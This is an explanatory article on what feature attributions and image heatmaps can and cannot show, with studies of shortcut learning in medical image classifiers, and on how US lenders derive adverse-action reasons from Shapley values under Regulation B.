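If all four groups are equally large, Alice's Shapley values for approval are −0.17 for her credit and −0.11 for her gender. Causal Shapley values are the same, because neither feature causes the other. The paper's alternative method holds fixed some of what actually happened to Alice, such as whether she failed a credit check, and ranks gender first. It requires a full causal model of how the bank decides, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to have.

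### When influence on the output does indicate a cause

Cheng and colleagues worked out when a simple test of the model reveals a direct cause in the world. The test switches a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, keeps the other features fixed, and averages the change in the output over many cases. They prove that this average is non-zero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

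- **The data match a causal graph.** The graph has no loops, and two variables are independent in the data exactly when the graph implies it.
- **The model is exact.** Its outputs equal the true probabilities of the outcome for every combination of features.
- **Nothing is hidden.** The data include every relevant variable.
- **No feature is an effect of the outcome.**

A feature with an average score of zero can still be an indirect cause. If losing a job leads to default only by draining savings, and the model includes savings, job loss gets a score of zero.

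Credit and diagnostic models tend to break different conditions. A lender can meet the fourth condition by using only information from before the loan, which a later default can't have affected. Diagnostic models usually can't meet it, because they use symptoms and test results, which are effects of the disease. Lenders have more trouble with hidden causes, such as an illness or a divorce that happens after the application and may lead the borrower to default. Even if a lender recorded every cause, no trained model is exact, so its model might still use a redundant feature, as the lung-cancer model may have used coffee.

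Cheng and colleagues relax the third condition if each hidden direct cause has a recorded cause or a recorded direct effect. The test then also picks out these recorded features as substitutes for the hidden causes, along with some false positives. Some false positives are features that affect a substitute but have nothing to do with the outcome. For example, if blood sugar is a hidden cause of later eye damage and the glucose reading is its substitute, the meal is a false positive of this kind.

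Such a feature has no association with the outcome on its own, so an analyst can detect it with a simple check on the data, such as comparing the rates of eye damage among people who ate before the test and people who didn't. This check would not correct the sign for BMI, because BMI is associated with diabetes. It could also lead the analyst to wrongly dismiss two causes that matter only in combination, a possibility that the first condition rules out by assumption.

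In the simulations, the test's results agreed with the true direct causes 93 to 99 percent of the time when no variables were hidden. Agreement fell to 80 to 86 percent when two direct causes were hidden and had no recorded substitute, and to 69 to 74 percent when six were. The formula printed for this agreement can't be right, because it could never give a value below 100 percent, so it is unclear how much false positives lower these figures.

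Two models can be equally accurate even when one gives more weight to indirect causes. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on simulated car-insurance data to predict the cost of damage to a car, and both were 98.6 percent accurate. In the logistic regression, the six features with the largest effects all described direct causes, namely damage to the car and theft. In the random forest, which combines many decision trees, features describing the severity of the accident ranked fourth and fifth, although accidents affected the cost only indirectly.

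### Published research that treats scores as findings

Researchers often draw conclusions about the world from these scores without checking these conditions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5 percent treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Some used them to infer which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied, and one recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression. The rate was 16.1 percent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies a rate of over half among the rest.

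Human coders and a language model both classified the papers, and the researchers settled disagreements. Deciding whether a sentence concerns a prediction or an outcome takes judgement, so the percentages are approximate. The 42.5 percent includes claims about association as well as claims about causes.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions would be correct. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from known formulas, trained the best model they could find for each, and compared its explanations with the formula. SHAP and LIME usually got the direction and relative importance of the main features right. But on some datasets, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true ranking fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

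These conditions were favourable because the features in each formula produced the outcome directly. None of them was an effect of the outcome, as the glucose reading was. Real data could therefore give worse results.

Higher accuracy made a correct explanation more likely but did not guarantee one. For each dataset, the researchers compared ten models whose accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation between features was the main reason explanations were unreliable, since a model can then replace one feature with another with little loss of accuracy.

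Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their explanations agree. In their simulations, agreement was a good sign that the ranking was correct. But this check would not expose a suppressor, because every accurate model of the glucose example subtracts the meal, so the meal would get a negative score in all of them. More broadly, they advise using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and then testing these by other means. A trial or a sound causal study would catch this error.

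### Explaining a diabetes estimate correctly

In Martin and Haufe's breakfast simulation, a patient with a glucose reading of 120 after an average breakfast has a probability of diabetes below 1 percent. With the same reading and no breakfast on record, that probability would be about 99 percent. If she had actually skipped breakfast, her reading would have been 96 and the probability would still be below 1 percent.

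| Statement | True here? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "With this reading, the estimate would be higher if you had not eaten." | Yes | A second run of the model with the meal changed |
| "Skipping breakfast would have raised your estimate." | No | Knowledge of how meals change the reading, then a run of the model |
| "Eating breakfast protects you from diabetes." | No | A trial or another causal study |

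A doctor could tell her that the reading is high for someone who has fasted, but that her breakfast accounts for it. The doctor would be using the meal to interpret the test, without claiming anything about what prevents diabetes. In the second simulation, a doctor who saw BMI's negative score should not tell an overweight patient that her weight protects her. The doctor would need studies of people who lose weight to judge whether losing weight would lower her risk.

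## What does a heatmap show about why an image was classified as it was?

A heatmap shows which regions of an image a model's output seems to depend on. It doesn't show which property of those regions mattered, and it can miss a region that would have been enough for the classification by itself. A heatmap of a medical scan that highlights exactly where a doctor would look is still weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

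### How software makes a heatmap

The model takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and returns a score for each class, such as "wolf" or "pneumonia". A heatmap explains one of these scores. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can produce heatmaps, and three other methods are also common.

A gradient map colours each pixel by the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel's brightness. These maps tend to look grainy because neighbouring pixels can have very different slopes.

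Grad-CAM works with larger patches. Developers designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, called channels, and each channel records where one learned pattern appears. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a network that turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

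1. Find the slope of the class score with respect to each cell of a channel, and average the slopes. This average is the channel's weight.
2. At each cell, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the grid over the image.

Suppose one channel responds to round bright shapes and has a weight of 2, while another responds to straight edges and has a weight of −1. A cell where these channels have values of 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell where they have values of 0 and 4 gets −4, which Grad-CAM shows as 0, so the map doesn't show what counted against the class. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the map is too coarse to outline a small lesion.

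Occlusion covers one region at a time, for example with a grey square, and runs the model again:

score of region R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Occlusion with a 10-by-10 grid takes 100 extra runs of the model. Since occlusion intervenes on the model's input, a large drop in the score proves that replacing the region with that particular cover changes the output. The cover is the reference, and it can mislead. For example, the model might classify a black square over a lung as a collapsed lung, which also appears dark.

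### Why a pixel is a poorer unit than income

Unlike income on a loan application, a pixel can mean different things in different images. The pixel in row 150, column 90 may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next because the second patient stood slightly to the left. An image of 320 by 320 pixels also has 102,400 pixels, and changing one rarely changes the model's score. Regions are easier to interpret, but a person or a program has to draw them. If LIME's software puts a lesion and a healthy rib in the same patch, they share an attribution score.

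One advantage of pixels is that covering some of them leaves the others unchanged, whereas a change in a person's income may also change their debts. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats pixels as correlated but not causally connected. It adds that a partly covered picture is still valid, since a real object can block the camera's view. That is convincing for street photographs, but X-rays do not normally have a grey rectangle over one lung. A model's response to such an X-ray may be as arbitrary as a credit model's response to an applicant with an impossible combination of details.

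Even a heatmap that marks a lesion precisely doesn't show whether the classification depended on the lesion's brightness, outline, texture or size. To find out, someone has to change one property and leave the others alone, for instance by darkening the lesion without blurring its edge.

A heatmap is even less suited to explaining a negative result. If the model classifies a lung scan as "no tumour", there is no tumour to highlight, and the result depends on every part of the lung looking clear. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, list explanations of absence among the cases other approaches have struggled with.

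### Shortcuts that heatmaps revealed

Heatmaps became popular partly because they exposed models that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME's explanation highlighted the snow instead of the animal. The classifier's errors confirmed that it relied on the background, since it labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers described the cue as snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, because the map could not show which of the two the classifier used.

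Twenty-seven students who had taken a machine-learning course also saw the results. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. Heatmaps for a horse classifier highlighted a line of text in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer labelled the picture a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled that picture a horse. This strongly confirms that the classifier relied on the tag, because the researchers changed nothing else and tested both removing and adding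 it.

A reviewer could easily have missed the tag. If one horse picture in five has it, the chance that three randomly chosen pictures all lack it is 0.8³, or 51 percent. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes more generally that individual heatmaps cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. It describes SpRAy, a method that makes heatmaps for a whole set of images, compares each pair of maps, and groups similar ones. A person can then examine a cluster of maps that all highlight the same corner.

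The best-known early case in medicine is *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was almost always right, and its heatmaps highlighted corners containing the markers that radiographers use to show left and right. To check whether a pneumonia model would use such differences between hospitals, they varied the gap in pneumonia rates between two hospitals in the training data. A larger gap improved the model's results on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from an outside hospital. The pneumonia model was therefore using the hospital as a cue, though this test does not prove that it identified the hospital from the markers.

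Adding a marker to images directly tests whether a model relies on it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty group and trained models to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to images that a model had placed in other age groups, and counted the model as relying on the tag only if this switched the prediction to pre-puberty more than 85 percent of the time.

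### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the model recognises birds. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that drops negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original signs, but the bird was still visible because both methods multiply by the input's values.

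For the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network could only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could take for a sensible explanation. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model, and its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps.

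*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this result. In its experiments, different models had learned to classify different objects in the same image. Guided Backprop now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The paper accepts that a map should depend on the model, but argues that the choice of task confounded the original comparison.

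Grad-CAM also passed a more recent test, in which Chapagai and colleagues reset only the final layer of their convolutional X-ray network. The new maps had a correlation of just 0.03 with the old ones. Passing shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the map describes the network accurately.

### Whether people notice an unknown shortcut

The students in the wolf study had an easy task because snow is visible and the classifier relied on it heavily. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about the possible shortcuts.

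| Median rating of a model that relied on a shortcut | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps lowered the median rating by one point in both groups, while the warning alone made no difference. Even with heatmaps, neither group clearly rejected the model.

The researchers also compared heatmaps by computer, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. For bone-age models that relied on the tag, four methods' heatmaps of tagged images scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. Those scores are fairly good, but heatmaps for models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a reviewer could easily have concluded that a sound model was using the tag. All four methods also performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, which is a property of a region rather than an object in it.

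Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another program to use the models' heatmaps to identify which ones relied on the shortcut, and tested it on models it had not seen. On images of simple drawn shapes, it was right 80 percent of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for added noise, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some of this information was present even when the image didn't contain the shortcut. A hospital looking for an unknown shortcut would find this hard to copy, though, because the program learned from models whose shortcut was known.

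*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes an exercise in which a model learns to associate a white corner square with cars. It recommends Grad-CAM over a plain gradient map for images that lack the square, because the model still responds to that corner. But it warns that such tools help only people who know to check.

### How well heatmaps locate disease

A common test of medical heatmaps is whether the hottest point falls inside the area that a radiologist outlined. Chapagai and colleagues applied it to 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on images from another US hospital. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline 57.5 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the vision transformer. When other radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline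 88.8 percent of the time. Results varied greatly by disease. For the convolutional network, the Grad-CAM rate was 96.4 percent for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training images, but only 5.3 percent for thickened lung lining at two hospitals in Vietnam.

The high figure for hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is always in about the same place. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) checked for this by comparing a box drawn around the heatmap's hottest area with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere, such as the centre of the image. Under a lenient scoring rule, a fixed box located every enlarged heart. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the comparison boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat them on four to seven findings, so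 the test was hard but not impossible.

These figures measure agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness to the model. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a corner marker, an accurate heatmap will miss the lung. A low hit rate can mean that the map is wrong or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Qiu's own method combines the classifier's map with a second map of how unusual each patch looks compared with other X-rays. This improved agreement with the radiologists' boxes under strict scoring, but the combined map matched the effects of covering patches, a test of faithfulness, less well than the two standard methods did.

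A hospital mostly wants to know whether a heatmap can reveal that a particular diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47 and 66 percent of the models' reported findings were false, depending on the model and the site. For each finding, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, then calculated how often a correct finding scored higher than a false one. At the hospital that supplied the training images, the correct finding scored higher 48 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 52 percent for the transformer, compared with 50 percent by chance. Using the models' own confidence as the score instead gave 65 and 66 percent.

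In Vietnam, heatmap concentration on the chest became somewhat informative for the convolutional network, at 62 percent, but confidence was still more informative. Keeping only the more confident half of the network's findings reduced the share that were false from 57 to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50 percent. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based check set up before the move never helped noticeably and made the check worse for this network in Vietnam.

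This measure is crude, because a heatmap can lie entirely within the chest and still highlight a harmless shadow. False findings often have sensible-looking maps for the same reason. The model reports a lesion because something in the chest resembles one, and the map highlights that area.

### When either of two regions is enough

Occlusion can fail even when it measures every change correctly. Suppose a model outputs 1 (disease) if it detects a lesion in the lung, a hospital marker in the corner, or both, and 0 (no disease) otherwise. One patient's X-ray contains both the lesion and the marker.

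| Region covered | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Lesion | 1 | 0 |
| Marker | 1 | 0 |
| Lesion and marker | 0 | 1 |

As in the either-or version of the loan model, changing only the lesion or only the marker has no effect. Occlusion therefore gives both regions a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant patch of shoulder. A gradient map can fail in the same way. If L and M stand for how visible the lesion and the marker are, a smooth version of the rule is L + M − LM. The slope for the lesion is 1 − M, which is 0 when the marker is fully visible.

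*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images that real networks could classify from a small patch alone, yet removing that patch did not lower the networks' confidence. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues describe a bus partly hidden by a person. The network could recognise the bus from the rear tyre alone, or from the front tyre and a very small piece of the rear one.

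Philosophers and computer scientists have a theory for such cases, called actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. That test fails here for the same reason that occlusion does. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a broader one, under which something can also be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other changes. Those other changes must not alter the outcome by themselves. The degree of responsibility is

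responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

Covering the marker is one change, and it leaves the output at 1. Covering the lesion as well changes the output to 0, so k is 1 and the lesion's responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The marker's responsibility is also ½, by the same steps with the two swapped. The patch of shoulder has a responsibility of 0, because covering it never changes the output, whatever else is covered. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) adapts this definition to parts of images and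 presents a program that estimates responsibility.

Shapley values also give the lesion and the marker ½ each if the reference is an image with neither. The two measures differ when the classification requires both regions.

| Model's rule | Occlusion score of each | Shapley value of each | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both regions are needed | 1 | ½ | 1 |

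Shapley values divide an output of 1 equally in both rows, so they cannot distinguish the two rules. Responsibility can distinguish them, but it does not divide the output into shares, and the responsibilities in the second row add up to 2. A responsibility of ½ doesn't mean that the lesion supplied half of the diagnosis.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) calls causes with a responsibility below 1 "weaker". That word could mislead a doctor, because the marker in this example is enough to get a healthy patient diagnosed with disease.

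The definitions also vary. Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* uses a later one, under which the lesion and the marker are a cause only jointly, and each is part of that cause. The paper illustrates this with two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest that one match would burn down. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues define "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the region. If each region counts as one unit, the lesion and the marker would each get 1 when either is enough and ½ when both are needed, the reverse of the values in the table. A heatmap labelled "responsibility" therefore has to come with the definition used.

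Exact responsibility is also slow to compute, because it can require checking every combination of regions. Even covering each possible pair of cells in a 10-by-10 grid takes 4,950 runs. The programs save time by splitting the image into four sections, testing their combinations, and subdividing only the sections that matter.

### What a clinician or patient may conclude

In one study, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only its predictions and by 9.1 points when they also saw heatmaps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An unbiased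 model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 dermatology experts who diagnosed skin conditions and 104 lay people who played blackjack. Explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The main explanations were lists of recognisable signs, such as "plaque" or "scale", and only some participants also saw heatmaps, so the study reveals little about heatmaps alone. It does show that agreement with a model is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped, because the model can be wrong, as the dermatology model was on 3 of the 10 images.

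If the method passes the randomisation tests, a patient who sees a red patch over her lung can take it as a rough indication of where the model found evidence. She should not take it as the outline of a disease, or as a second opinion that confirms the first. In a convolutional network like the one Chapagai and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM's cell totals, before it removes the negative ones, add up to a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant, so the map shows the same evidence as the score, spread over the image.

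If a heatmap highlights a hospital marker on an X-ray, a radiologist has good reason to investigate but no proof that the model relies on the marker, since heatmaps sometimes highlight markers that a model ignores. She can test this by covering the marker and rerunning the model, then adding the marker to X-rays of healthy patients. In the constructed case, covering the marker would change nothing, but adding it would make the model classify every healthy patient as diseased. If the heatmap highlights the lung instead, she still has to read the X-ray herself.

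## How do lenders turn scores into the reasons they must give?

A lender can turn a model's score into reasons by sorting the features into a few groups, comparing the refused applicant with an approved one, and naming the groups with the largest Shapley values. US law requires the stated reasons to be accurate but does not prescribe a method for choosing them. The same model can therefore yield different reasons for the same applicant, depending on whom the lender compares her with.

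### What an adverse action notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and amendments in 1976 added the duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses credit or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit must notify the applicant. For a new application, it must do so within 30 days after the application is complete. The notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

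The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone on the basis of a scoring model may name only factors in that model, and it may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

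The commentary is otherwise permissive. It sets no number of reasons, though it warns that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary describes two acceptable methods of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and name the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

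Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. They are harder to apply to a model in which the effect of card use depends on the length of the credit history, because neither factor has its own points. Lenders can use Shapley values to assign points to each factor in such a model.

A model may also be only one stage of the decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score is neither high enough to pass nor low enough to fail, and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. A feature attribution can supply only the reasons that come from the model.

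The applicant may receive a second list, of the key factors that lowered their credit score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in its decision must disclose the score and up to four of these factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the credit score, and disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

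Shanklin and colleagues identify two aims in the history of the 1976 amendments. The first is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to base it on a forbidden ground. This only works if the notice reflects how the lender decided, since otherwise a discriminating lender could name an innocent factor. The second aim is to inform applicants, so that they can improve their position or correct errors in their records. Letting lenders leave out how a factor counted works against this aim, because an applicant given only "length of credit history" as a reason does not learn whether a longer or shorter history would have helped her.

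### How the rules stand in December 2026

The CFPB's final rule amending Regulation B, issued on April 22, 2026, kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. According to the bureau's summary on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes designed for particular groups. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's note *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

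The change makes the limits of a notice more important. The lender from the earlier example uses a model that scores people only on whether they live in district A, where most members of one ethnic group live. An accurate notice names the district but does not show that the lender refuses this group more often than others. The regulation no longer treats that effect as a ground for a claim.

In a separate rule of May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped the requirement that lenders report to the bureau their reasons for refusing small-business loans. This removes one possible source for checking the reasons that lenders give applicants.

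The CFPB withdrew two circulars on algorithmic credit decisions on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In the first, from 2022, the bureau confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if a complex model makes those reasons hard to identify. The second, CFPB (2023), addressed whether lenders could rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately describe the decision. In its press release, CFPB (2023), the bureau said that the act does not allow "check-the-box exercises" that fail to inform consumers accurately.

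The bureau withdrew both circulars in a batch of dozens of documents (Federal Register, 2025), on the grounds that guidance should reduce the burden on companies, that the bureau was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody needed to rely on non-binding guidance. It did not claim that either circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

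Lenders that use complex models must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the act, the regulation and the commentary. But the bureau announced in the same notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that state attorneys general and other federal agencies also have powers in this area.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, will add its own duties from January 1, 2027. It replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that an "adverse outcome" under the new act includes a materially worse price as well as reduced access to a service. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data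 used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, a summary by the security company Bright Defense, adds that a plain-language description of the decision is due within 30 days.

In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline, and on December 2, PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the state had adopted its rules. Early enforcement may be light, because the attorney general's office promised while the rules were in draft to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making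 Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, published a procedure for choosing reasons while working at the US bank Wells Fargo. The bank later applied for a patent on it, which does not establish that it uses the procedure for real notices. The procedure has four steps:

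1. Put closely related features into groups that an applicant would recognise as one reason, such as "past-due accounts".
2. Choose a reference that the model would approve.
3. Calculate a Shapley value for each group, switching all the features in a group from the reference's values to the applicant's at once.
4. Name the groups with the largest values.

The score here is the log odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. Nair and colleagues prefer log odds because credit models usually add effects on that scale.

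They demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features, modelled on credit-bureau data. A neural network predicted default within 18 months, and the lender refused anyone with a predicted probability above 25 percent. The reference had favourable feature values and a default probability of 1.6 percent. The table shows how the procedure divided the gap in log odds between this reference and two refused applicants.

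| Group of features | Applicant with 29% default risk | Applicant with 86% default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59% | 30% |
| Past-due accounts | 0% | 76% |
| Credit inquiries | 36% | 0% |
| Balances | 4% | −6% |
| Share of credit in use | 1% | 0% |

The first applicant's notice would list the length of her credit history and her recent credit inquiries. The second applicant's would list past-due accounts and the length of credit history.

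Grouping changed the second list. Taken separately, the model's three measures of late payment received 31, 29 and 17 percent of the gap, while length of credit history received 26 percent. A two-reason notice based on single features would therefore have listed late payment twice, in slightly different words. Grouping also avoids some impossible applicants, such as one with no past-due accounts but a large past-due amount, and it reduces the calculation from 1,024 model runs to 32.

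A group of features still needs a name that is specific enough. In an example from the CFPB's commentary, a lender that refuses someone because her credit report shows delinquent debts must give those debts as the reason, not just tell her that it used a credit report. A single factor covering everything from the credit bureau would be too vague for the same reason.

Nair and colleagues also argue that if experts expect risk to rise with a feature, such as the number of late payments, the model should never predict lower risk when that feature increases. Without this constraint, a notice can name a factor that affected the prediction in the opposite direction from what a reader would assume. They applied the constraint to six of their model's ten features. Total debt was not one of them, and the second applicant's debt slightly reduced her predicted risk even though it was far above the reference's.

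They were also wary of models built from decision trees, whose output moves in jumps. Two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a jump, leaving the lender no sensible way to explain why it refused one of them. Lenders still use such models widely, and Agus Sudjianto, one of the paper's authors, has since worked on reasons for the decisions of tree-based models.

The weakest part of the demonstration is its reference. The first applicant's log odds were only 0.22 above the approval line, but the procedure divided the whole 3.24 gap between the applicant and the reference. About 93 percent of what the shares explain is therefore the difference between an applicant who barely qualifies and an excellent one. Nair and colleagues describe this reference as one option among several and say any approved point will work with their method, but different points can produce different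 reasons.

### One applicant, three leading reasons

An invented scorecard shows this without the complication of interacting features. The applicant earns points for each factor and needs 70 to pass, but she has 60. The numbers in brackets show how far she falls short of each comparison.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
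| Payment record | 20 | 24 (4) | 35 (15) | 40 (20) |
| Card use | 15 | 17 (2) | 24 (9) | 40 (25) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 (10) | 14 (4) | 25 (15) |
| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 11 (−4) | 14 (−1) | 20 (5) |
| Total | 60 | 72 (12) | 87 (27) | 125 (65) |

In this population, people who just pass tend to have blemished payment records offset by long credit histories. Compared with them, the applicant's main problem is her short history, followed by her payment record. Compared with all applicants, her main problem is her payment record, followed by her card use. Compared with a perfect score, her main problem is her card use, followed by her payment record.

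Because the scorecard only adds points, the shortfalls in the table are also the exact Shapley values, and LIME or integrated gradients would give the same values with the same reference. The results differ only because of the choice of comparison. The official commentary describes the first two comparisons, so a lender can use either. Nair and colleagues describe using references at or near the best possible values as common practice. A lender could defend that choice here as well, since it produces the same two factors as the second comparison, in a different order.

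### The case for a reference near the approval line

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender should compare refused applicants with a profile close to the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her, and the approval line separates those two results. The first method in the commentary already uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. A nearby reference also helps inform applicants, because it shows where they fell short of qualifying rather than of a perfect profile. On the scorecard, the applicant needed 10 more points. The comparison with people who just passed explains a gap of 12 points, while the comparison with a perfect score explains a gap of 65.

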